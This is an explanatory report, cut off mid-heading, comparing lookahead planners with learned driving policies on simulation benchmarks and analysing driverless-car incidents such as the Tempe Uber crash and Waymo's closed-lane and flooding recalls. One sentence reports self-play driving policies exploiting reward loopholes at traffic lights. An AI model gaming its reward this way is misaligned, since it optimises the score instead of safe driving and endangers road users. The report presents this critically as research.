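*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) tested a combination of two planners on both benchmarks. One is PDM-Closed, which simulates 15 proposals and picks the best. The other is a version of the learned planner FlowDrive with added rules. It generates 30 candidate paths and follows the one that PDM-Closed's scorer rates highest (*FlowDrive*, 2025), so it already includes some lookahead.

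At every step, Mosaic does the following:

1. Each planner proposes a path.
2. A verifier assumes that other road users will keep their speed and direction. It rejects any path that would cause a collision within two seconds.
3. A scorer picks the better of the paths that pass.
4. If neither path passes, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s².

The scorer uses this formula, in which every term lies between 0 and 1:

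score = collision × road × direction × progress gate × (7T + 5P + 2C)/14

The first three terms penalize collisions, leaving the road and driving against traffic. The progress gate penalizes paths along which the car barely moves. T measures the time to a possible collision, up to three seconds, P measures progress and C measures comfort. Suppose one planner proposes passing a parked van (T = 0.6, P = 0.9, C = 1) and the other proposes slowing down behind it (T = 1, P = 0.3, C = 1). If the other terms are all 1, passing scores 0.76 and slowing scores 0.75, so the car passes. If T for passing fell to 0.5, the car would slow down.

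| Planner | nuPlan, non-reactive | nuPlan, reactive | interPlan, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of human driving | 93.53 | 80.32 | 14.76 |
| FlowDrive, learned only | 91.21 | 85.37 | 36.96 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 92.12 | 41.23 |
| FlowDrive with added rules | 94.81 | 92.96 | 44.05 |
| Mosaic | 95.56 | 94.18 | 54.10 |

Every planner does far worse on interPlan, even PDM-Closed, which has no training data for the scenarios to differ from. The two planners combined score 1.2 points higher than the better one alone on reactive nuPlan and 10 points higher on interPlan.

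### What prevented the collisions

On reactive nuPlan, each planner alone caused 25 collisions in the 1,118 scenarios, while Mosaic caused 16. Le Large and colleagues removed parts of Mosaic to find out why.

| Configuration | Collisions | Scenarios with a score of zero |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, original | 25 | 35 |
| FlowDrive with added rules, original | 25 | 32 |
| Both planners, no verifier | 40 | 38 |
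| PDM-Closed with Mosaic's verifier and brake | 17 | 28 |
| FlowDrive with added rules, Mosaic's verifier and brake | 15 | 23 |
| Full Mosaic | 16 | 17 |

With the new verifier and brake, a single planner is as safe as two. The second planner reduces the number of scenarios that score zero for any reason, but not the number of collisions.

The planners' original checks worked only below 5 m/s and braked at 4.05 m/s², whereas Mosaic's check works at all speeds and brakes at 8 m/s², so the experiments do not show how much the harder braking contributed. A rough calculation for a stationary obstacle gives some indication. With two seconds of warning, a car at speed v is 2v meters away and needs v²/(2a) meters to stop at deceleration a, so it can stop in time if v is below 4a. That is about 16 m/s (58 km/h) with the gentler brake and 32 m/s with the harder one. At city speeds, the gentler brake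 would usually have been enough, so extending the check to all speeds probably mattered more for stationary obstacles. Harder braking helps more when another vehicle turns across the car's path and the prediction comes late.

According to Le Large and colleagues, ten of the 16 remaining collisions were unavoidable because the scenario started with a crash under way or the recording contained objects that were not there. If the original planners' totals include the same ten, the other collisions fell from 15 to 6.

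### How often the second planner has an answer

A fallback is useful only if it has a safe path when the main method does not. Mosaic's verifier rejected FlowDrive's path in 0.37% of time steps, PDM-Closed's in 0.45%, and both in 0.12%. So when it rejected FlowDrive's path, it accepted PDM-Closed's about two-thirds of the time.

If the two planners had failed independently, both would have failed in 0.0017% of steps, about one-seventieth of the actual figure. Some overlap is inevitable because both planners face the same dangerous scenes and the verifier judges both with the same forecast. Multiplying two planners' failure rates, as Mobileye's theorem does for independent systems, can therefore greatly underestimate how often both fail.

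It is less clear how much planners' failures overlap in general. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) finds that different families of planners largely share their hard cases under a strict safety test. Under an older metric, the overlap between their failures was only 17% to 44%.

### Where the gain on interPlan comes from

Le Large and colleagues also give scores for each type of scenario. The PDM-Closed column here includes Mosaic's verifier and brake.

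| Scenario type | PDM-Closed | FlowDrive with added rules | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | 18.12 | 17.85 | 17.85 |
| Overtaking a parked vehicle | 9.19 | 26.63 | 26.85 |
| Crashed cars | 0.00 | 0.00 | 29.80 |
| Lane change, medium traffic | 61.20 | 41.00 | 62.01 |
| Lane change, heavy traffic | 61.72 | 38.62 | 63.02 |
| Lane change, light traffic | 62.26 | 68.02 | 65.08 |
| Edging around a parked vehicle | 73.76 | 82.40 | 81.51 |
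| Jaywalking pedestrian | 53.63 | 78.42 | 86.16 |

More than half of Mosaic's gain over FlowDrive comes from lane changes in medium and heavy traffic, where Mosaic scores about the same as PDM-Closed, a planner that cannot change lanes. When Hallgarten and colleagues tested PDM-Closed in these scenarios, it scored 62 without ever reaching the lane it needed, because it earned points for driving safely and comfortably in the wrong one. Mosaic may have made most of its gain in these scenarios by giving up on difficult lane changes, which can be the right decision but does not complete the trip.

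The result for crashed cars is more impressive because each planner scored zero on its own. Switching between them may have let one finish a maneuver that the other had started. But there were only ten scenarios of each type, so the combined score of 29.80 could come from just three successes.

Mosaic gains almost nothing in construction zones or when overtaking, where neither planner reliably proposes a way past the obstacle. Mosaic's scorer may also contribute, because it penalizes driving against traffic. Overtaking in these scenarios requires using the oncoming lane, and interPlan waives its own penalty for doing so.

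### Giving the planner more maneuvers

Better predictions would not help the PDM-Closed planner much. In non-reactive interPlan tests, *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) replaced the planner's constant-speed forecasts with perfect knowledge of what other road users would do, which raised its score only from 42.52 to 46.96. With no predictions, it scored 15.74, so PDM-Closed does need predictions, but constant-speed forecasts provide most of the benefit.

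Giving the planner more maneuvers to choose from helps much more. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) extends PDM-Closed into a planner called RAD, which recalculates its possible routes at every step and considers neighboring lanes, including those for oncoming traffic. RAD also tries paths from a library of human driving, such as swerves, and gives extra credit for getting closer to the destination. When something blocks the road, it relaxes the penalties for leaving the normal driving area or direction. RAD scores 72 on interPlan, compared with 42 for PDM-Closed. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that many scenes researchers call hard are difficult only in their geometry, and that a planner can solve them if it can change lanes.

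These results suggest that lookahead helps most with new arrangements of familiar objects, but only when the planner has suitable candidate plans to choose from. PDM-Closed's lead over the purely learned FlowDrive shrinks from 6.8 points on reactive nuPlan to 4.3 on interPlan. RAD's lead over LAD, Ghosh and colleagues' own learned planner, grows from 10 points on a set of difficult nuPlan scenes to 32 on interPlan.

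The comparison with LAD somewhat overstates RAD's ability to handle the unexpected. The learned planner had never trained on scenes like those in interPlan, but RAD's designers knew about blocked lanes and wrote a rule for them. A blockage that nobody anticipated would be a harder test for RAD.

Learned planners may also be better than these scores suggest. *GRID-Planner* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports an interPlan score of 57.25 for a learned planner. But it gives an older system, Diffusion Planner, 52.90, while Le Large and colleagues give it 24.71, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. *ExecDiffuser* (2026), which also gives Diffusion Planner 24.71, reports 38.35 for its own learned planner, close to LAD's 40.

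### Making the learned policy the fallback

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual order by using a learned policy as the fallback. In its hybrid system, PDM-Closed does the routine driving, and the learned policy takes over if all 15 of PDM-Closed's proposals would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress. The policy generates several actions, and the system still uses lookahead to choose among them, simulating each for one second and picking the best.

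The policy was trained by *self-play*, a kind of reinforcement learning in which copies of the same policy drive all the vehicles in a simulation. It was rewarded only for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and reaching the goal.

To test the hybrid, the researchers built a benchmark, BehaviorBench, from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. It has 1,000 highly interactive scenarios, such as merges and blocked lanes, and 1,000 chosen at random. A run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. The simulated traffic can follow the Intelligent Driver Model, replay its recorded movements or use learned driving styles.

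| Test | PDM-Closed | Learned policy | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive scenes, Intelligent Driver Model | 24.1 | 45.1 | 57.1 |
| Interactive scenes, replayed traffic | 20.7 | 37.1 | 52.4 |
| Interactive scenes, mixed driving styles | 12.7 | 42.6 | 44.9 |
| Interactive scenes, cautious drivers | 8.4 | 40.1 | 39.1 |
| Random scenes, Intelligent Driver Model | 63.9 | 58.1 | 69.1 |
| nuPlan, reactive | 92.1 | 67.2 | 92.5 |
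| interPlan, reactive | 41.7 | 42.1 | 43.2 |

The learned policy is much better than PDM-Closed in interactive scenes and worse in routine ones. The hybrid beats both in nearly every test. On interPlan, the hybrid scores only 1.6 points higher than PDM-Closed, equivalent to one or two more successful scenarios out of 80.

Distelzweig and colleagues chose their interactive scenes partly by whether reaching the goal required a turn or a lane change, and PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, so their results don't show that learned policies are better than lookahead in difficult situations. A planner like RAD might need the policy's help much less often.

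The policy almost never crashed when driving among copies of itself, but its collision rate was about ten times higher among vehicles that followed the Intelligent Driver Model. Training for up to 100 billion steps did not eliminate the difference. The policy had learned to drive among drivers like itself, so other drivers' behavior was unfamiliar.

The best fallback is the method that can do what the main one cannot. A planner can help when the main method is a policy that brakes too gently or misjudges other drivers, and a policy with a wider repertoire can help when the main method is a planner with a short list of maneuvers. Putting the planner first also removes the need for a separate detector of unfamiliar scenes, because the car can switch to the fallback when the planner finds no acceptable maneuver. The switch will not happen, however, if the forward model wrongly predicts that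 one of the maneuvers is safe.

### A learned driver facing debris and blocked roads

The planners in nuPlan receive the positions of surrounding objects directly from the simulator. A 2026 student project at Carnegie Mellon University tested RAP, a learned driving policy that has to work from camera images. The students edited obstacles into recorded images and looked at how RAP's planned path changed.

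Jaywalking pedestrians were inserted into 144 scenes at each of several speeds. At 3 m/s, RAP planned to stop before the pedestrian in 49% of scenes, although stopping was physically possible in all of them. It did so in 8% of scenes at 7.5 m/s and almost never at 13.1 m/s.

When it encountered broken-down cars, road blockages, debris and lane closures, RAP responded more to large objects than to small ones and largely ignored small debris. It sometimes steered around an obstacle at low speed but did not plan a complete stop. Above 7.5 m/s, it did not react to blocked roads. Stop signs, school zone signs and speed limit signs had almost no effect on its path, even though they changed the features its vision network computed.

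The students trace the weak braking to the training data. The hardest braking in the 103,173 scenes was 4.84 m/s², and there was no emergency stop to imitate. Lookahead has a clear advantage here because a planner's braking limit comes from what the car can do, not from what drivers did in the recordings. It can brake at 8 m/s² if nothing gentler works in simulation.

The students also argue that RAP perceives the pedestrians but has not learned to act on them. When their input to RAP showed the car already braking at 2 m/s², it planned to stop in 97% of scenes at 3 m/s. But a car that kept braking at that rate would stop within 2.25 meters whether or not anyone was in the road, so the test does not show that RAP recognized the pedestrian. If it did not, a planner using the same vision network might also fail to stop.

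These tests were open-loop, meaning the car never moved along its new path. In a closed loop, RAP might have reacted as the car got closer. RAP is also not the strongest learned driver available. *DriveZero* (2026), a report from the carmaker Xiaomi, lists scores on NAVSIM's navhard test of 39.6 for RAP and 57.1 for Xiaomi's own camera-based policy.

### How much the simulations prove

The nuPlan and interPlan results measure planning with almost perfect perception. A planner given the exact outline of every traffic cone can find a way between them, but a real car might detect only half of the cones or mistake their positions. Such errors would degrade both methods, and the benchmarks do not show which they would affect more.

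The scoring also favors lookahead. PDM-Closed, RAD and Mosaic choose paths with formulas that resemble nuPlan's score, and the hybrid in BehaviorBench ranks the policy's actions with that benchmark's score. These planners therefore optimize roughly what the benchmarks measure, whereas a policy that imitates human drivers loses points wherever human driving departs from what the benchmark rewards. Mosaic's results do not depend on precisely chosen weights, since halving or doubling the main ones changed its score by at most 0.33 points, but the measures it weights still come largely from the benchmark.

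Simulated traffic is another problem because vehicles that follow the Intelligent Driver Model are predictable, so a simple forward model can forecast them easily. *nuPlan-R* (2025) tested planners in more realistic simulated traffic and found that rule-based planners lost their advantage. PDM-Closed's BehaviorBench score fell from 24.1 to 12.7 in mixed traffic, which is consistent with that finding.

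Even the best scores are low for a safety system. Mosaic's 54.10 on interPlan means the car often crashed, got stuck or drove badly, and its average score in construction zones was below 18. Combining RAD with LAD raises the score only from 72 to 74, which is equivalent to fewer than two more successes across the 80 scenarios.

### Strong policies without lookahead

A policy can learn through self-play instead of from recordings that lack crashes and emergency stops. GIGAFLOW, trained purely by self-play, scores 93.8 on reactive nuPlan without training on any nuPlan data, just behind Mosaic's 94.18. According to Distelzweig and colleagues, its training took ten days and covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometers. The training also varied the rewards, so the simulated drivers behaved in many different ways. This makes the policy less likely to meet behavior on the road that it did not encounter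 in training.

DriveRL, Xiaomi's policy for driving from object positions, has since passed Mosaic, scoring 94.25 on the same test without lookahead. On a harder set of nuPlan scenes, it scores 89.18 in reactive mode, while PDM-Closed scores 75.19. It learned by trial and error in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once. Xiaomi has also driven it in real traffic with a small fleet, but reports only a demonstration on a crowded urban road, without accident or intervention rates.

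Xiaomi then added lookahead to the finished policy. The search samples up to 64 possible first actions and simulates each for five steps. It replaces the policy's choice only if another action scores clearly better. Lookahead raised the average score across six nuPlan tests from 93.01 to 93.57. The score on the harder scenes in reactive mode hardly changed, at 89.15.

The gain is tiny compared with the 2,000 Elo points that search added to AlphaGo Zero, and it is the most direct evidence against Russell's expectation that driving would resemble Go. But the policy already scored near the top of the scale, so the test could not have shown a large gain. The search also draws its candidates from the policy, so it cannot choose an option the policy does not propose. *DriveZero* reports no interPlan score for the policy, with or without the search. Testing both versions on interPlan would better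 show whether search helps in unfamiliar situations.

Self-play is also hard to get right. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies in a similar way on a real city's map, but the policies fell short of GIGAFLOW. Some exploited loopholes in the rewards at traffic lights, and the policies had no incentive to stop at stop signs. A wrong objective therefore leads to bad driving whether the car optimizes it during training or while planning on the road.

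### Models that reason or imagine

*Vision-language-action models* take in camera images and can produce a written explanation along with a driving action. In principle, reasoning in words could help a car interpret unfamiliar cues, such as a police officer's signals.

So far the benchmark results are modest. LAD, which works from object positions instead of images, can write up to ten tokens (words or parts of words) and then output a path in 102 milliseconds. It scored 40 on interPlan. Navtest, a NAVSIM test, uses real camera images but does not let the car react and replan. *DriveZero* lists a navtest score of 89.1 for the vision-language-action model AutoVLA. PDM-Closed, which was given the true positions of all objects, also scored 89.1, and Xiaomi's best camera-based policy scored 95.3.

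Language models may be better at choosing a maneuver than at generating a path. Hallgarten and colleagues had a language model choose every second whether to follow the lane, merge left or right, overtake or stop, while PDM-Closed planned the details. With a small Llama model, this combination scored 53 on interPlan, compared with 42 for PDM-Closed alone. Language models that output the path directly scored between 16 and 22. The combined system often switched back and forth between overtaking and waiting until it was stuck. These language models are several generations old, so current ones might do much better.

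A written explanation is not lookahead, because a model can generate a warning that a pedestrian may step out without calculating where the car would be when that happens. A *learned world model*, a network that predicts how a scene will change after a given action, comes closer. If the car uses it to compare several actions, the network is a forward model and the car is looking ahead, even if the prediction and comparison both happen inside one neural network.

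Many systems use world models only for training. *DriveZero* cites Think2Drive, AdaWM and Raw2Drive as systems whose policies learn inside a world model. Such a policy may benefit from the simulated experience, but the car can look ahead in a new situation only if it also runs the model while driving. Like any learned forward model, a world model may also have the same gaps as the policy if both learned from the same recordings.

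### Russell's forecast and the industry

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, predicted that AI would probably move away from end-to-end deep learning in the coming decade and return to systems made of separate parts with clear meanings, based on logic and probability. Deep learning would mainly connect these systems to raw sensor data. One reason he gave was that deep learning often generalizes badly, which might contribute to the failure of projects such as self-driving cars. Another was that engineers can analyze and correct a system more easily if they know what each part represents. He noted that many researchers disagreed with his prediction.

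Self-driving companies have mostly moved away from the modular approach and towards end-to-end driving. Russell gave Waymo as an example of the modular approach, but Waymo now generates paths with a large learned model. Nvidia, Tesla, Wayve and Waabi have also moved towards end-to-end driving.

Part of Russell's forecast has held up better. Waymo and Nvidia still pair their learned models with separate safety systems. In Xiaomi's road tests, the learned policy chose the actions, while separate modules detected objects, mapped the road and navigated. Russell also wrote that clearly defined parts could themselves be learned, so using more learning does not in itself contradict him.

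The forecast was about modular design, and a modular car can drive without comparing simulated futures, as Xiaomi's does when its search is off. The industry's choices are also weak evidence about whether lookahead makes cars safer, because companies choose designs partly for cost and speed of development. A direct test would put the same car through the same unfamiliar scenes with lookahead on and off.

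## What has happened on public roads when driverless cars met the unexpected?

A driverless car can mishandle a hazard in three ways. In a *sensing* failure, the car does not detect the hazard. In an *interpretation* failure, the software detects something but misjudges what it is, what it means or where it will go. In a *choice* failure, the software understands the hazard but does not find a good action. Lookahead mainly improves the choice of action, though its forward model also contributes to interpretation.

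Most recent cases involve Waymo. Its cars plan their paths, but Waymo has published only part of the design, so an incident shows how the car behaved but usually not which component was at fault. For the same reason, these cases do not show what a car without lookahead would have done. They also leave out odd situations that cars handled well, because those rarely make the news.

The table gives the diagnosis that best fits the public evidence on each case.

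| Case | Likely type of failure | Would better lookahead have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, Tempe, 2018 | Interpretation, then choice | Yes, with a better forward model |
| Waymo, closed ramps in Phoenix | Sensing or interpretation | No |
| Waymo, coned-off lanes in the Bay Area | Interpretation or choice | Only with different scoring |
| Waymo, police traffic break | Interpretation | Only if the forward model included blockades |
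| Waymo, officer hidden from view | Interpretation | Probably |
| Waymo, flooded lanes | Choice | Probably |
| Waymo, trolley tracks | Unknown | Perhaps, before the car reached the tracks |

### The Uber crash in Tempe

The oldest and best-documented case happened on the night of March 18, 2018, when an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used data from the car to reconstruct what its software had detected and predicted. The car was traveling at about 44 mph (20 m/s).

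| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted movement | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and other | Stationary, or along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 to 2.5 s | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
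| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Into the car's lane | Steering plan no longer works; one-second wait begins |
| 0.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and begins to slow gently |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software predicted her path incorrectly. Whenever it changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions in its predictions. It predicted that an unidentified object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

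The Uber car was therefore looking ahead, but with a poor forward model. Even the crude constant-speed forecasts of PDM-Closed would have predicted that she would enter the car's lane, as long as the software kept a record of her movement. The car was about 104 meters away 5.2 seconds before the impact. Braking at the gentle 2.5 m/s² of the fallen-tree example, after a half-second delay, would have stopped it in 90 meters.

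The software also responded poorly once it had detected the danger. Uber's engineers had added the one-second wait to keep the car from braking hard at false alarms. After the wait, the design allowed hard braking only if it would prevent the collision entirely. By then the collision was unavoidable, so the car slowed only gently and struck Herzberg at about 39 mph. Assuming the brakes took half a second to act, a car that braked at Uber's limit of 7 m/s² without waiting would have hit her at roughly 30 mph.

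Uber had accepted slower reactions to reduce false alarms, and relied on a safety driver to compensate. The driver had been looking at a phone. The investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's weak safety practices as a contributing factor.

### Closed ramps in Phoenix

Waymo began offering freeway trips to the public in November 2025. In April 2026, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into freeway construction zones, once on April 11 and five times on April 19. Waymo reported this to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, which published the filing as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Arizona's transportation department confirmed that the cars had entered State Route 51 during pavement work, according to KGUN 9, a local television station.

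Waymo said the cars "did not recognize" the signs, which could mean that the cameras failed to pick them up or that the software failed to interpret them. In either case, a planner whose map shows the ramp as open will plan straight through the closure, because in its simulations the ramp is empty, nothing collides with the car, and the trip goes quickly. The scoring formula in Mosaic, the combined planner from the previous section, would probably give this path close to a perfect 1, even after a longer search.

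A verifier that checks for collisions would not have helped either, because driving past a sign is physically harmless until the car reaches workers or equipment. But the road agency had planned these closures in advance, so an up-to-date map could have kept the cars away even if they never learned to recognize the signs.

Five of the six entries happened on the same day. Waymo's cars run the same software, so a closure that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next, whereas human drivers make their mistakes more or less independently. But if Waymo notices the first entry quickly, it can close the ramp on every car's map.

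### Coned-off lanes in the Bay Area

On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into freeway lanes with active construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger on Highway 101 that month, said the car "went through the cones and then sped up straight away" (ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026)).

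Waymo told NHTSA that the cars failed to recognize the construction zone, "inappropriately" gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Failing to recognize the zone is an interpretation failure, like the one that probably occurred in Phoenix. If the cars gave priority to the wrong hazard, that is a choice failure, and a lookahead planner can make the same error if its scoring is wrong.

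Suppose a vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. The planner predicts a 2% risk of collision if the car stays in its lane. A collision carries a penalty of 1,000, so the expected penalty for staying is 20. The lane behind the cones is empty, and the designers have set the penalty for crossing the cones at 5, so the planner moves the car into the closed lane. If they had set that penalty above 20, the car would have stayed in its lane and braked.

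A planner is especially likely to choose a closed lane because it has no traffic. At 65 mph, a car covers about 145 meters in five seconds but needs about 183 meters to stop at 2.5 m/s², including a half-second delay. A planner with a five-second horizon could therefore enter the lane before its simulations reached the workers, and then have to brake harder than 2.5 m/s². A longer horizon helps only if the sensors can detect the workers at that distance. A terminal cost for ending the plan in a closed lane doesn't require the car to detect the workers, only to know that the lane is closed.

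Waymo suspended freeway driving on May 19 and in June recalled 3,871 cars, every one that could drive on freeways without a human driver. Because Waymo owns the cars, a recall is mostly a software update. According to the amended filing, the new software recognizes construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, slows the car when it may be in one, and responds better to emergency vehicles in these zones. Waymo also made it easier to use *remote assistance*, in which a person elsewhere answers queries from the car or suggests a route while the car still drives itself.

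These changes address recognition, priorities, speed and outside help. None of them is described as a deeper search, which suggests that Waymo did not think the amount of lookahead was the main problem. The lower speed is especially useful because the car can react before it is sure what it has entered. In the example above, halving the speed from 65 mph cuts the stopping distance from 183 meters to about 49.

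### Back on the freeway

Waymo began to resume freeway driving on June 25, and public trips returned on July 29, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Waymo said the new software included "advanced scene recognition".

The problem came back in the fall. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the new recall documents that Waymo cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Waymo had updated its software on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. In the three incidents after that update, cars entered lanes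 that construction crews had closed with cones.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, described three Waymo cars entering a closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. This is probably the same event, but the published dates differ. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates it to November 5, which would be before the update. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on November 17, places it in the previous week, which fits November 9 and would mean that the update failed to prevent it.

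On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. It concluded that the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, and it noted that the latest entries occurred despite the corrective actions after May 18 (MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026)). The ban stays in place until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo then paused freeway trips in its other markets. It stressed that the Route 101 entries had caused no injuries or collisions and, according to Potter, called them "largely isolated incidents".

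Waymo filed the new recall on November 19 for 4,488 cars with its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, apparently its whole fleet. Waymo says that in "unusual circumstances" a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The company is keeping the cars off freeways while it works on a remedy.

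The summer update did not solve the problem, though it may have made entries rarer. Nobody outside the company can calculate the change without knowing how many closures the cars passed before and after it. Construction zones are common, and after May Waymo had good reason to train and test on them, so the recurrence suggests that closures are not simply too rare for a policy to learn. Each crew arranges its signs, cones and vehicles differently. Most closures are therefore new arrangements of familiar objects, where lookahead should be strongest, but the car most needs to know that the arrangement means the lane is closed, and simulation does not supply that information.

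### The police traffic break on Interstate 280

At about the same time, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to get past a *traffic break*, in which police cars slow or hold back traffic behind them. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that one or more patrol cars typically turn on their lights and zigzag slowly across the lanes so that nobody can pass. This gives crews ahead time to clear the road.

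The California Highway Patrol was holding traffic while crews cleared debris near John Daly Boulevard. According to Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, a Waymo car edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated, and officers closed the gap. The car then rejoined the line. Rivers adds that it briefly drove onto the shoulder. Potter dates the event to November 6, while Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, dates it to November 10.

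The car evidently detected the patrol cars, because it tried to steer around them, but it apparently did not recognize them as a deliberate roadblock. Waymo's statement, as MyNewsLA quotes it, mentions the construction zones on Route 101 but does not explain this maneuver.

A lookahead planner might behave this way if its forward model treated the patrol cars as ordinary slow vehicles. The planner would predict that the gap would stay open, and it would favor passing because that makes progress. A policy that had learned to overtake slow traffic might do the same, so which method the car used cannot be determined from the video.

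A planner that keeps track of hidden intentions could do better. Suppose it starts with a 5% probability that a weaving patrol car is holding back traffic. When the Waymo car moves towards the gap, the patrol car swerves in front of it. If 90% of officers holding back traffic would do that, but only 2% of other slow drivers would, Bayes' rule raises the probability to 70%. A second swerve raises it to 99%. The planner should then predict that the gap will close again, and keep the car in line.

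This works only if the forward model, through its design or training data, includes the possibility of a blockade. If a blockade's starting probability is zero, no number of swerves can raise it, and the planner will keep looking for a way past. A human driver who has never heard of a traffic break can still guess what it means from seeing police officers do it. Hogan, who did not know the practice at first, slowed down and stayed behind. A vision-language model might make the same inference, but those in the earlier tests were often too slow or raised too many false alarms.

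### Moving off too soon

Waymo's other November recall concerns intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that it came after a collision in which a Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily hid the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6, before it filed the recall.

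Lookahead would probably have helped here if the planner had kept an estimate of what it could no longer see. If a truck passes between the car and the officer, the car loses sight of the officer whether or not the officer is still there, so by Bayes' rule losing sight of the officer is no evidence that the officer has left. The planner should continue to assume that the instruction applies and that the officer may be waving other traffic through. In simulations where other traffic is coming through, moving off leads to a collision, while waiting delays the car by a few seconds.

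A system that plans only from what it currently detects would lose the instruction once it stopped detecting the officer. Waymo has not said whether this happened. Its software might instead have kept a record of the officer but treated the instruction as out of date.

Waymo cars had earlier made a similar mistake around school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus with flashing red lights would, in certain circumstances, drive on before the lights went out or the stop arm folded back. The cars had detected the bus and begun to stop, so sensing had not failed, at least at first. A planner would avoid this mistake only if it had a rule or penalty that kept the car stopped until the signals ended. Otherwise, if no child were in view, its simulations would show that driving on was safe and saved time.

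As with the closed lanes, Waymo's update to fix the school bus problem may not have been enough. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is investigating whether the fix failed, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

### Flooded roads

Waymo recalled cars in May 2026 after some had driven into flooded roadways (Parks, *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*). The defect is the clearest example of a choice failure. On faster roads, a car may detect a flooded lane that could be impassable and "slow but not stop", according to Waymo's description in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

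The car cannot easily tell how deep the water is, and stopping on a fast road is also dangerous because another driver may hit the car from behind. A lookahead planner can weigh these risks. If stopping has an expected penalty of 10 and driving into deep water has a penalty of 1,000, the car should stop whenever the probability of deep water exceeds 1%.

Slowing down can be a sensible first step because a slower car needs less room to stop. It can get closer, take a better look and watch whether other vehicles get through before it has to decide. A branching plan would have the car slow down, then continue if the water proved shallow or stop before reaching it if not. Waymo's cars sometimes slowed down, as such a plan would require, but then continued when they should have stopped.

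The planner would still need a forward model that includes water. If the model contained only the road surface and other vehicles, the simulated car would drive through the flood as if the road were dry. A cautious default, such as treating standing water of unknown depth as an obstacle, can partly substitute for modeling water, but the car would then also stop for many harmless puddles.

By April 20, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it developed a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA. Like its response to the freeway closures in November, these steps kept the cars away from situations they could not yet handle instead of improving the cars' decisions. Such limits work well when someone can predict where the trouble will be, as with heavy rain at a known low point, but they do little against a surprise such as a burst water main.

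### The trolley tracks in San Diego

On November 17, a driverless Waymo car got stuck on trolley tracks at a crossing in downtown San Diego. The gates were down and the warning lights were flashing as a train approached. The car damaged a gate arm by reversing through it to get off the tracks, and there were no reports that a train hit the car, according to *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, an entry in The Machine Record's register of robot incidents, which draws on press reports.

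The entry gives no reason, from Waymo or anyone else, why the car stopped there. It may have followed other traffic onto the crossing and found no room on the far side, or stopped too late for the lights. If the far side was blocked, lookahead could have prevented the problem. A planner that required every plan to end in a safe state would not have entered the crossing until it predicted enough space beyond the tracks.

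Breaking the gate was probably right, because a damaged barrier is much less serious than a collision with a train. It is unclear whether the car's software chose the maneuver or someone at Waymo helped. If the software chose it, the car did something its rules would normally forbid, because the alternatives were worse. A lookahead planner can make that choice if it scores deadly collisions as worse than minor ones.

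Many of the safety checks in earlier sections do not make that distinction. A verifier that rejects every path with a predicted collision would have rejected the path through the gate, and Mosaic's emergency braking would then have left the car on the tracks.

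## What if lookahead finds no safe action either?

Once the Waymo car in San Diego had stopped on the trolley tracks, it had no safe way out. A lookahead planner returns the best of the actions it has simulated, even if all of them are bad. Designers therefore have to set a level of predicted risk above which the car rejects the planner's choice and uses a last resort, such as stopping or asking a person for help. This works only if the planner predicts the danger, and in many cases it does not.

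### How lookahead fails

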